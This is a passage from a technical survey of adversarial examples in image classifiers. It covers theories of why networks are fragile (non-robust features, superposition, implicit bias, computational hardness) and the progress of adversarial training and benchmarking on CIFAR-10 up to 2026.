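If every label is reversed instead, the first sum is −w, and the second classifier is right only when ε exceeds half the distance between the two class averages. The perturbations then have to outweigh all the visible differences between the classes, so the fixed-label experiment is a much stricter test.

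Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024) proved that neural networks can generalise from mislabelled adversarial images. *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* covers networks with one hidden layer whose training images are all at right angles to one another. Under these conditions, even perturbations of a few pixels contain enough information about the classes for a new network to generalise. A second paper, *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, allows any data distribution. It shows that a wide network trained on mislabelled adversarial examples makes the same predictions as one trained on clean images with correct labels. The proof assumes two classes, randomly labelled adversarial examples and a fixed last layer.

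These theorems support the claim that perturbations carry information about the classes. But a result that holds for every data distribution can't show that photographs contain a special kind of feature that people miss. In the linear case, the perturbation is a faint copy of everything the first classifier uses, including the visible patterns. The second paper also assumes random labels, so its results apply to the version of the experiment in which Goh found leakage.

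### Do other kinds of learning use these features?

If non-robust features are real regularities of images, other ways of learning might be expected to find them as well. The philosophical paper *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asked whether they are real aspects of the world or artifacts. Li and colleagues put a version of this question to the test. They rebuilt images using either a robust or an ordinary network as the filter, as in the experiment of 2019, and trained new networks on them in four ways. One was ordinary training with labels. The other three don't use labels:

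- Contrastive learning gives similar internal responses to altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling fills in missing patches.
- Diffusion training removes added noise.

They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal responses and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with natural images. On CIFAR-10, the lowest of the four ratios was 0.791 for images rebuilt from the robust network and 0.307 for images rebuilt from the ordinary one. On Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, images rebuilt from the ordinary network gave a ratio of 0.645 when training used labels but 0.074 when it used contrastive learning.

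Adversarial examples likewise transferred well between three network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained in different ways, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of learning and are not really useful.

This limits the features account without refuting it. A network trained with labels on such images still classifies natural photographs well, so the patterns predict the labels. The low ratios show that a method without labels tends not to learn them, perhaps because a faint pattern that only helps to separate the classes is of no use in its training task. The filter was itself a network trained with labels, so it would have kept the patterns that suit that kind of training. But Li and colleagues also tried filters trained by the other methods, and those features didn't carry over either.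 The explanation of transfer must therefore assume that the networks have learned in similar ways as well as from similar data.

### Superposition

A more recent explanation puts the fragility in the way a network stores its features. A layer with d dimensions can hold d directions at right angles to one another. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. If feature i has the direction v_i, of length 1, and the strength a_i, the network reads feature j as

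a_j + Σ a_i (v_j · v_i)

where the sum runs over all the other features and measures their interference. Normally few features are present at once, so the interference is small. But suppose 50 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2. An attacker who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 50 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1 to the target, as if it were fully present. As in the panda image, many small changes add up.

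*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) found that small artificial networks became more vulnerable as they stored more features per dimension, but was tentative about whether this applies to real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025) took the idea further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, training small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. Making the features rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip where features paired up along opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition, leaving fewer features stored per dimension.

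In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), a later version of the paper on narrowed layers from the previous section, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues built a task whose correct label they could recompute after any change to the input. Each input holds separate evidence for several classes, and the label is the class with the most evidence. When the internal layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, 1,000 attempts at each budget produced no adversarial examples. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity between 0.92 and 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions score about 0.

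The group also varied which classes tended to appear together in the data. When the classes were independent, networks trained from different random seeds arranged their features differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred between them. When a single strong pattern linked all the classes, the arrangements were almost identical, and 98 per cent of attacks transferred.

Stevinson's results weaken one argument for non-robust features. Nakkiran's faults didn't transfer between networks, which made transfer look like a sign of a useful pattern in the data. Compression causes the fragility in Stevinson's task, since a network with enough dimensions has no adversarial examples on the same kind of data, yet the attacks can still transfer almost perfectly. Gorton and Lewis also suggest that superposition can explain the relabelling experiments, because a perturbation would contain many useful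 features that interfere with the target. They offer this as an interpretation, not an experimental result.

The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a layer's activity from a small number of features, on ordinary and adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The autoencoders worked better on the more robust networks, which suggests less superposition. In the last stage of one network, adversarial images made with PGD activated 2.8 times as many features as clean images. But if adversarial examples come from non-robust features, a robust network's activity should also be easier to rebuild, because the network has dropped those features and has fewer to store. Gorton and Lewis had no way to change superposition in a real network and measure the effect.

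Stevinson and colleagues partly controlled the overlap between classes by narrowing the layer just before the output. With two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the overlaps predicted an attack's side effects on the other classes well, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation was only 0.16. In the earlier version of the paper, they found low robust accuracy at every width, so something other than overlap in this layer must make the wider networks fragile. It could be interference in earlier layers or non-robust features. The group says that superposition is enough to cause adversarial examples but may not be necessary, and presents it as an addition to the older explanations.

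The two explanations have different implications for whether a larger network could be more robust. Gorton and Lewis point out that if superposition is the main cause, a network of a given size can become robust only by storing fewer features. In that case, a wider network could keep the features and separate them, which would fit Christiano's guess that today's networks are too small. Extra width wouldn't stop a network from using a faint pattern that really predicts the label, because using it would still lower the loss.

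## Networks trained on clustered data: a robust solution exists and gradient descent misses it

The non-robust features explanation is that networks learn faint patterns that do predict the label, and the superposition explanation is that networks have too little capacity for their features. The training algorithm is not the cause in either explanation. Theorists have also studied data for which a robust and equally accurate network exists, and found that gradient descent still ends at a non-robust one, however wide the network is.

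### Can a classifier of photographs be both accurate and robust?

If two classes of images overlapped or nearly touched, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. For every training and test image, they found the closest training image with a different label. The table shows the smallest L-infinity distances, excluding a few noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels.

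| Collection | Test image to training image | Training image to training image | Usual attack budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

If two images are more than twice the attacker's budget apart, the attacker can't make them identical even by changing each by the full budget. All four collections meet this condition.

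The group then proved that separated classes always allow an accurate and robust classifier. Suppose any two classes are at least 2r apart. For each class i, let

f_i(x) = (distance from x to the nearest member of class i) / r

and choose the class with the smallest value. A cat has f = 0 for "cat" and at least 2 for every other class. Moving it by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so "cat" still has the smallest. The function is also smooth, with a Lipschitz constant of 1/r. In the earlier example with a helpful but fragile second coordinate, accuracy and robustness conflicted because the two classes overlapped.

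"Nearest member" means the nearest of all possible cats, not just those in the training set. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured only samples and that the full classes may be closer together. The test is also fairly easy to pass, because two CIFAR-10 photographs are far apart in L-infinity distance if even one of their 3,072 pixel values differs greatly.

The universal approximation theorem guarantees a network close to this function. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (2019) shows that a simple method called interval analysis can prove some such network robust. Interval analysis takes a whole box of inputs and calculates a lower and an upper limit for each unit in turn. These limits are often too wide. For example, ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) is always 0, but if x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval analysis treats the two terms as independent and puts the result between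 −0.2 and 0.2. The paper proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any tolerance, there is a ReLU network whose limits on every box are within that tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum. *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (2020) extends this to many other activation functions. Networks can therefore represent a provably robust solution, but these theorems don't show that training will find it.

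### Two networks that fit the same clusters

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) studied data in k clusters, each with one of two labels. The cluster centres have length √d in d dimensions and are nearly at right angles to one another. The clusters are therefore far apart, so closeness between the classes can't explain the fragility.

Suppose the data has d = 10,000 dimensions and k = 100 clusters, 50 positive and 50 negative. The cluster centres are exactly at right angles to one another, and the points have almost no scatter around them. Each centre μ_j is at distance 100 from the origin and about 141 from every other centre.

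A robust network has one neuron per cluster:

h_j(x) = ReLU(2 μ_j·x/d − 1)

The robust network's score is the sum of the positive clusters' neurons minus the sum of the negative ones. Each neuron outputs 1 at its own cluster's centre. At any other centre, the value inside the ReLU is −1, so the neuron outputs 0. To change the answer, an attacker has to switch one neuron off and another with the opposite label on, which takes a change of about 71, half the distance between two clusters.

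A second network has only two neurons. The positive neuron's weights are the sum of the 50 positive centres divided by d, the negative neuron's are the same for the negative centres, and neither has a constant term. The score is the first output minus the second. At a positive centre it is 1 − 0 = 1, so this network is just as accurate. But it uses only the average of each class, and an attacker can exploit that:

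1. A point at a positive centre has a component of 100 along that centre's direction and 0 along the other 99.
2. The attacker lowers the component along each of the 50 positive directions by 1 and raises it along each of the 50 negative directions by 1.
3. Each of these changes shifts a neuron by only 0.01. Together they lower the positive neuron from 1 to 0.5 and raise the negative one from 0 to 0.5.
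4. The score is now 0, and anything slightly larger flips the answer. The whole change has a length of √100 = 10.

The averaging network fails at a distance of √(d/k), which would drop to about 3 with 1,000 clusters. The network with one neuron per cluster would still withstand changes of up to 71.

### Why training ends at the fragile network

When many parameter settings fit the data, gradient descent reaches only some of them. Researchers call this its implicit bias and usually study it to explain why networks generalise well. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) used it in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* to explain why networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples.

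They start from a theorem by Lyu and Li and by Ji and Telgarsky about gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Once a two-layer ReLU network classifies every training example correctly, its parameters keep growing, because larger scores lower the loss further. Their proportions settle, however, and they satisfy the first-order conditions (those that a minimum has to meet) of this problem:

minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(x_i) ≥ 1 for every training example i

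In a linear classifier, an example's distance to the boundary is its score divided by the length of the weight vector. The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 therefore put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples, which helps robustness. In a two-layer network, the size of the parameters no longer measures that distance. If both networks in the example are scaled to make their parameters as small as possible, the squared parameters add up to about 200 for the robust network and 0.28 for the averaging one. Nearly all of the robust network's total comes from the constants of −1, which keep each neuron inactive on other clusters, and the output weights that go with them.

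Vardi and colleagues give a similar pair of networks for d training points at right angles to each other. The robust network withstands changes of size up to √d/2, while the other network, which has smaller parameters, fails at a change of size 2√2, however large d is.

Meeting the first-order conditions doesn't guarantee a minimum, so neither example shows where training ends. The proofs therefore cover every solution that meets these conditions. In each one, every neuron's weights are a weighted sum of training examples. Frei and colleagues showed that the total weight on each cluster is of similar size, so the network responds to changes along all k cluster directions at once. If each label has a fixed share of the clusters, adding a single perturbation with a length of order √(d/k) to new points of one class, and subtracting it from those of the other, changes the network's answer for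 nearly all of them. Yet there is also a network that withstands perturbations of length √d/8.

The perturbation depends only on the data, so it transfers to every two-layer network that training might reach. This is another explanation of transfer, and it doesn't assume that the data contain faint patterns that people overlook.

The result holds for any width and any starting weights, provided training reaches a low enough loss. Other theorems show that a smooth fit needs many parameters, but here even a network with plenty of them can be fragile. That counts against Christiano's guess that networks are too small, at least for ordinary training. The data don't make fragility unavoidable either, because when the clusters are tight, a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example withstands changes of order √d.

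Vardi's theorem covers only training sets with fewer points than the dimension d, but experiments showed the same effect in larger sets. With up to d^1.5 random training points, a single perturbation much shorter than √d flipped the classification of every point whose score was close to the lowest. These points made up at least 92 per cent of the data. Varying the network's width from 100 to 8,000 neurons made almost no difference.

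Haldar, Xing and colleagues (2024) object in *Adversarial Vulnerability due to On-Manifold Inseparability* that attacks as large as the one in this example are comparable to the signal and that people would notice them. The attack here is a tenth of the input's length, whereas an L2 budget of 0.5 is about a fiftieth of a typical CIFAR-10 image's length. Shrinking the attack to a fiftieth would take 2,500 clusters at right angles to one another, in a space with only 3,072 dimensions. This simple kind of averaging therefore can't explain all of the fragility of image classifiers.

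### Changing what the neurons learn

*Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) proved that gradient descent comes close to the averaging network itself in a finite number of steps. Min and Vidal (2024) had conjectured this in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*. The proof requires small starting weights, a fixed output layer and data with far more dimensions than clusters.

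The averaging begins while the weights are still tiny and training mainly changes their direction. Each example that activates a neuron moves the neuron's weights towards or away from that example, depending on its label. A ReLU has a slope of 1 wherever it is active, so all these examples pull equally hard. Suppose a positive neuron starts with a weight of 0.03 along one positive cluster and 0.01 along another. After equal pulls add 1 to each, the weights are 1.03 and 1.01, so the first is only about 2% larger than the second, when it was originally three times as large.

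Min and Vidal changed the activation function so that the difference grows instead. They raise the ReLU's output to a power p and divide the result by the length of the neuron's weight vector raised to the power p − 1. With p = 3, the pull is proportional to the square of the cosine between the neuron and the example, so the first cluster pulls nine times as hard as the second. The neuron then tends to line up with a single cluster. They proved that a classifier with one such neuron per cluster withstands changes of up to about 0.71 when the centres have length 1, compared with 1/√k for the averaging classifier. They conjecture that training reaches this classifier, and simulations with ten clusters support the conjecture.

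They also trained networks with one hidden layer to tell even digits from odd ones, and to sort photographs into ten arbitrary groups using features from a larger network. Higher powers made the networks more robust on both tasks without reducing accuracy. But the neurons did not learn one digit each, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement.

Li and colleagues kept the ReLU but trained the network to predict each point's cluster instead of just its class. They proved that each neuron then converges to one cluster centre, which makes the resulting two-class classifier about as robust as possible. The implicit bias of gradient descent leads to this robust network. The finer labels alone don't guarantee it, since the group also constructed a fragile network that fits them almost perfectly.

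On real images, they merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. A network trained on all ten labels was more robust at telling the two groups apart than one trained on the two group labels. But training on finer labels isn't enough to make a network robust. The ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the relabelling experiments was trained on all ten labels, and its robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 0.5 was zero.

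Adversarial training may repair a related fault. In *Feature Purification*, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li assume that each input combines a few features from a large set. According to Microsoft Research's summary, they proved that ordinary training gradually adds a small "dense mixture" of many features to each neuron. The mixture has little effect on natural inputs because each input contains only a few of those features.

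Suppose a neuron detects one feature with a weight of 1 but has a weight of 0.03 on each of 10,000 others. If ten of the others are present, each with a strength of 1 or −1, they typically shift the neuron by about 0.1. An attacker who changes all 10,000 by 0.0033 shifts it by 1, as much as if the main feature had appeared. This attack has an L2 length of 0.33, whereas producing the same shift through the main feature alone would take a length of 1.

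Adversarial training shrinks the mixtures and leaves the main feature, so the authors call the process purification. On CIFAR-10, perturbations that fool an ordinary network look like noise, while those that fool an adversarially trained one look more like recognisable features. The interference resembles superposition, but it builds up during training and doesn't depend on the network running out of capacity. The proof covers simplified data, and the authors consider their account provisional.

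### Weights that the data never correct

The attacks on clustered data use directions in which the data vary. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) studies directions in which the data don't vary. In the example of data on a line, the coefficient k kept its random starting value because x2 was always zero. Similarly, when the data lie on a linear subspace, the gradient for each neuron's weights in a two-layer network is a sum of multiples of training inputs, so it also lies in the subspace. The part of the weights perpendicular to the subspace therefore keeps its random starting value.

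Let d be the number of input dimensions and ℓ the number of directions off the subspace. If a of the network's m neurons are active at a data point, then with high probability the slope of the score in the off-subspace directions is at least

√(aℓ / (2md))

With half the neurons active and half the directions off the subspace, the slope is about 0.35. If it stayed constant, moving the input about 9 units would reduce a score of 3 to zero. That is a small change for an input with 10,000 values of about 1, which has a length of 100. Melamed and colleagues proved that such attacks exist and that the same direction works for all inputs, though their proof requires many more off-subspace directions than neurons.

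There are two simple remedies. One is to start with smaller weights, which reduces the slope in proportion. The other is an L2 penalty, which shrinks all weights slightly at every step. This gradually removes the random part because nothing in the data restores it. If each step shrinks the weights by 0.01 per cent, less than 1 per cent of the random part is left after 50,000 steps. In a test on MNIST digits reduced to 32 directions, smaller starting weights increased the distance to the decision boundary for attacks off the subspace and for unrestricted attacks, but had almost no effect on attacks within the subspace.

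Photographs lie close to a subspace, but not exactly on it. Melamed's group found that 216 directions account for 95 per cent of the variance in CIFAR-10, which leaves 5 per cent for all the others. Haldar's group argues that this remaining variance lets gradient descent correct the weights in those other directions, but only very slowly. The direction with the most variance limits the step size, because larger steps would overshoot there. If another direction has a ten-thousandth of that variance, learning in it takes roughly 10,000 times as many steps.

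The delay matters when the low-variance direction is needed to separate the classes. For example, wing length separates most birds from most insects, but telling a hummingbird from a large insect requires a feature such as a beak. On artificial data of this kind, a network reached perfect training and test accuracy within 100 passes through the data, but its boundary kept moving to a safer position long afterwards. Longer training and second-order methods both made networks more robust without training on adversarial examples. Second-order methods adjust the step to the curvature of the loss in each direction. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales signals inside a network, reduced the benefit.

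These experiments suggest that better fitting improves robustness, though the improvement comes after test accuracy has stopped rising. However, Haldar and colleagues note that discarding the low-variance directions before training hasn't made networks as robust as the theory about unused directions predicts.

### Could a robust classifier be too hard to compute?

Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, listed four possible reasons why every known classifier was fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has found the right algorithm yet. They constructed a task in which computation is the obstacle.

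The inputs in this task look like high-dimensional Gaussian noise. The two classes are well separated in a few hidden directions, but many of their moments (averages of powers, such as the mean and variance) match those of the noise. An extra coordinate also reveals the label, which makes ordinary learning easy, but its margin is so small that an attacker can erase it. Robust learning therefore requires finding the hidden directions, and a moderate number of examples contains enough information to find them.

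The group proved that no efficient algorithm in the statistical query model can find them. Such an algorithm learns about the data only through queries, each of which returns the average of some function over the data, with a small error. Gradient descent fits this description because a gradient is an average. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the dimension, even if the errors are exponentially small.

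This proof uses no unproven hardness assumption but covers only algorithms of this type. The group believes the task is hard for all algorithms but says it can't prove this.

A follow-up, *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), covers every polynomial-time algorithm, one whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. The result depends on the quadratic residuosity assumption, which states that no such algorithm can reliably recognise squares in arithmetic modulo N when N is the product of two large unknown primes. The task is to tell random bits from the output of a generator built on such an N. Anyone who knows the primes can do this quickly, and a classifier exists that withstands changes comparable in size to the inputs. Without the primes, a polynomial-time learner does little better than guessing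 unless it relies on an extra coordinate that an attacker can erase.

Neither result depends on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. The statistical query result is a proven minimum number of queries, so no algorithm for 3-SAT can affect it. The other result assumes only that no polynomial-time algorithm solves the quadratic residuosity problem, and this could be true even if 3-SAT can be solved faster than exponential time, since such an algorithm could still be far slower than polynomial time. Two other common hardness assumptions, the 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses, are also irrelevant because they concern the exact speed of solving problems that already have polynomial-time algorithms.

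A shortage of data now seems a weaker explanation for adversarial examples than it once did. In *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026) proved that when nothing is known about the distribution, robust learning needs the same number of examples as ordinary learning, up to a constant factor, whatever changes the attacker may make. Their method trains classifiers with the lowest possible error under attack on many random subsets of the data, then has them vote. The theorem doesn't cover computation time, and robust learning does need more examples for some distributions.

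Nobody has shown that recognising photographs is computationally hard in the way these constructed tasks are. On the clustered data, gradient descent finds a robust network once it has the cluster labels, so computation is not the obstacle there.

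## Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 from 2017 to 2026

Photographs don't come with cluster labels, so engineers who want a robust image classifier usually change the loss instead. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Madry, Makelov and colleagues proposed training a network on the worst version of each image that an attacker could produce within a fixed limit on changes to the image. Researchers have worked on CIFAR-10 with the same limit for nine years, using larger networks and far more training images. This is the longest test so far of Christiano's forecast that adversarial training would work given enough capacity and data.

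### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training lowers the average loss on the training images. Madry's group replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

min_θ E[ max_{‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The engineer chooses the parameters θ to minimize the largest loss that an attacker can cause by adding a change δ to the input. On CIFAR-10, the attacker can usually change each pixel value by at most ε = 8/255, or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1.

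Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. Madry's group approximated it with projected gradient descent (PGD), and trained on the result:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the training image.
2. Take a step with the fast gradient sign method, moving every pixel value up or down by a small amount α.
3. If a value is now further than ε from the original, move it back to the limit. Keep all values between 0 and 1. This is the projection.
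4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically ten times.
5. Adjust the network's parameters to lower the loss on the altered image.

Suppose a pixel value is 0.500, the random start moves it to 0.510, and α is 2/255, or about 0.008. If increasing the pixel value keeps raising the loss, the next two steps take it to 0.518 and then 0.526. A third step would take it to 0.534, which is over the limit, so the projection sets it to 0.531, where it stays unless the gradient changes sign.

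The attack makes training take much more computation. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) measures this computation in forward passes, each of which is one run of the network on an image. An ordinary training step takes about three. Adding a ten-step attack raises the total to about 27, of which 21 are for the attack.

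Training with a single attack step would take much less computation, but it often fails. Madry's group found that networks trained against the fast gradient sign method resisted that attack but misclassified every image under PGD. Researchers call this collapse catastrophic overfitting and are still working on it. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that avoided this collapse in only half of its runs. With an added safeguard, the method avoided it in all four runs, and a small network reached a robust accuracy of 50.45 per cent.

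Madry's group also found that robustness takes a larger network than ordinary accuracy does. On MNIST, their smallest networks could learn to classify clean digits, but when trained against PGD they gave the same answer to every image. Larger networks of the same design learned to resist the attack. On CIFAR-10, making the layers ten times wider raised accuracy under PGD from 43.7 to 45.8 per cent and clean accuracy from 79.4 to 87.3 per cent. The group argued, as Christiano later did, that a robust classifier has to compute a more complicated function.

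### Defences that hid the gradient

Many rival defences appeared at about the same time, and most of them failed. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to an attacker. The paper's attacks broke six of those completely and one partly, but adversarial training with PGD held up.

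Suppose a defence rounds every pixel value to the nearest tenth before passing the image to the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero and PGD never changes the image. The defence seems perfect, although the decision boundary may be as close to the image as before. To attack such defences, Athalye's group kept the rounding when they ran the network but left it out when they computed the gradient. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws.

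After this, researchers wanted a test that didn't depend on how hard inventors had tried to break their own defences. Croce and Hein (2020) combined four attacks into AutoAttack, which has no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. A third looks for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes to square patches and uses no gradient, so hiding the gradient doesn't stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four fail. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, reports that AutoAttack lowered almost all the originally published robust accuracies.

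The RobustBench leaderboard records the AutoAttack result and any lower figure that a tailored attack achieves. To keep the standard test reliable, it admits only defences that give the same output every time for a given input, have non-zero gradients and don't run an optimisation while classifying. In spring 2026 it listed 98 defended CIFAR-10 networks at the budget of 8/255. One of them, from 2020, had a clean accuracy of 93.79 per cent and a robust accuracy of 0.26 per cent.

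AutoAttack can also overestimate robust accuracy. One network from 2021 scored 71.28 per cent under AutoAttack, but only 64.20 per cent once the test also included adversarial examples made for the network it was based on. The MeanSparse method's score of 75.28 per cent would have put it in first place, but an attack that worked around its special activation functions reduced the figure to 73.10.

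Tracking the loss during an attack cannot replace measuring how often the attack succeeds. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded PGD attacks step by step on 3,000 images for each of several small clothing classifiers. The loss rose in much the same way in adversarially trained networks with quite different robust accuracies.

### Where the gains came from

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs and 10,000 test photographs, so one percentage point of accuracy is 100 test images. The table shows some of the main advances at the budget of 8/255, with accuracy in per cent. The figures up to 2024 come from RobustBench.

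| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Training with PGD | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| 2019 | A loss that compares clean and attacked outputs | 84.92 | 53.08 |
| 2019 | Extra unlabelled photographs | 89.69 | 59.53 |
| 2020 | A larger network and extra photographs | 91.10 | 65.87 |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images instead of extra photographs | 88.74 | 66.10 |
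| 2023 | 50 million better generated images | 93.25 | 70.69 |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images and a larger network | 93.68 | 73.71 |
| 2025 | A vision transformer, trained for longer | 95.76 | 74.97 |
| 2026 | Random noise and a filter in front of the network | 90.12 | 73.00 |

The first gain came from a new loss function, TRADES, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues introduced in 2019. It sums the ordinary loss on the clean image and a penalty, weighted by β, for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked images. Together with other changes in training, TRADES raised robust accuracy by nine percentage points on a network of the same design as Madry's.

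Most of the later gains came from data. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) used an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 extra training photographs from a web collection. Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) trained a WideResNet-70-16 network with and without extra photographs, which made their effect easier to isolate. With the extra photographs, robust accuracy was 65.87 per cent, compared with 57.14 per cent without them, and clean accuracy was 91.10 per cent, compared with 85.29 per cent.

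Generated images worked about as well. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) trained their image generators only on CIFAR-10's own 50,000 photographs, so the method needed no new ones. With 100 million generated images, the same network design reached 66.10 per cent. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) used a better diffusion model, which makes an image by removing noise step by step. On a smaller network, 20 million of its images gave 67.31 per cent, compared with 63.38 from 100 million of the older ones, so quality mattered more than number here.

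In 2025, Wu, Song and colleagues replaced the convolutional network with a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate (*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*). Their best network reached 74.97 per cent, but the RobustBench list from spring 2026 doesn't include it.

They also varied one factor at a time. A transformer with 85 million parameters, trained only on the real photographs, was 56.9 per cent accurate under PGD. When nine tenths of its training images were generated, this rose to 73.8 per cent. Enlarging the network to 302 million parameters raised AutoAttack accuracy only from 71.3 to 72.2 per cent, and training the smaller network three times as long raised it to 72.5 per cent. The best result combined the larger network with five times the training. Adding generated images therefore improved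 robustness far more than adding parameters, at least once the network was already large.

The 2026 entry in the table should be read with more caution. In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters*, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026) added random noise to each image and then smoothed it with an edge-preserving filter. Their best network scored 74.32 per cent under standard AutoAttack and 73.00 per cent under a version that averages over the randomness. In an earlier study, a network of the same design without the noise and filter reached 71.41 per cent after training on three times as many generated images. Stalder and colleagues suspect that the filter hides some of the gradient from the attack, which could inflate their scores. On smaller networks, they still found a gain under an attack they designed to get around this problem, so the improvement is probably partly real.

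### Why robust learning needs more examples

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) offers a reason extra images help so much. In its setup, two classes are normally distributed around opposite centres, θ and −θ.

Suppose each example has 10,000 inputs, every coordinate of θ is 1 or −1, and each input has independent noise with a standard deviation of 5. A learner can estimate θ by multiplying each training example by its label (1 or −1) and averaging the results, then use the estimate as the weights of a linear classifier.

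After training on a single example, each weight is the correct 1 or −1 plus an error of about 5. On a new example, these errors largely cancel while the correct parts add up. The score averages 10,000 for the positive class, with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so the classifier is right more than 99.99 per cent of the time.

An attacker who can change each input by up to 0.5 can shift the score by half the sum of the weights' absolute values. Errors in the weights don't cancel in this sum, which is about 40,700. The attacker can therefore shift the score by about 20,350, twice its usual size, so robust accuracy is practically zero. With perfect weights, the sum would be 10,000 and the largest shift 5,000, which is almost never enough to change the prediction. Averaging five examples gives a robust accuracy just over 50 per cent, and averaging ten gives more than 99 per cent.

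So in this case one example is enough for clean accuracy, but robustness requires about ten. Schmidt's group proved that this gap grows with the dimension d. At a noise level where one example gives good clean accuracy, every learning algorithm needs roughly √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, to be robust at a fixed perturbation budget. The shortage doesn't show up in clean accuracy, which is already nearly perfect.

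This is consistent with the theorem from the previous section that robustness does not increase the number of examples needed when the distribution is unknown. That theorem compares the hardest distributions for each kind of learning, and ordinary learning is unusually easy in Schmidt's example. Hanneke and Shaeiri also point out that choosing the single classifier with the fewest robust errors on the training set, the formal counterpart of adversarial training, can fail on new data even when a perfectly robust classifier is available. Their voting method avoids this failure.

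Real networks show a related problem called robust overfitting. As adversarial training continues, the loss under attack keeps falling on the training images while it rises on new ones. Training on generated images makes this overfitting harder because the network sees each one only once or a few times.

### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a reason why networks may need to be large as well. Suppose a model with p parameters fits n examples in d dimensions, and the labels contain some random noise. If the model fits the labels more closely than the noise should allow, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order

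√(nd/p)

when the inputs are scaled to a length of about 1. About n parameters are usually enough for a fit of any kind. A smooth fit, with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d, takes about nd.

The formula above comes from a counting argument. In high dimensions, a function with Lipschitz constant L has nearly the same value at most points drawn from a concentrated distribution, such as the uniform distribution on a sphere. The chance that any one such function matches n noisy labels is therefore tiny, of order e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent about e^p clearly different functions, ignoring logarithmic factors. For one of them to fit the labels, p must be at least about nd/L², which rearranges to the formula.

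For CIFAR-10, nd is 50,000 training images × 3,072 input dimensions, or about 154 million. The WideResNet-70-16 exceeds this with 267 million parameters, but the WideResNet-28-10 has only 36 million.

The figure is only a rough guide, because the law assumes that the labels are noisy and that the model fits the noise. It also assumes that the model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, whose values can't be enormous. Most importantly, it assumes that the inputs are concentrated as points on a sphere are, and in the measurements described earlier, photographs were much less concentrated. The relevant dimension may also be far below the number of pixel values. If it is closer to 216, the number of directions that hold 95 per cent of CIFAR-10's variance, nd falls to about 11 million.

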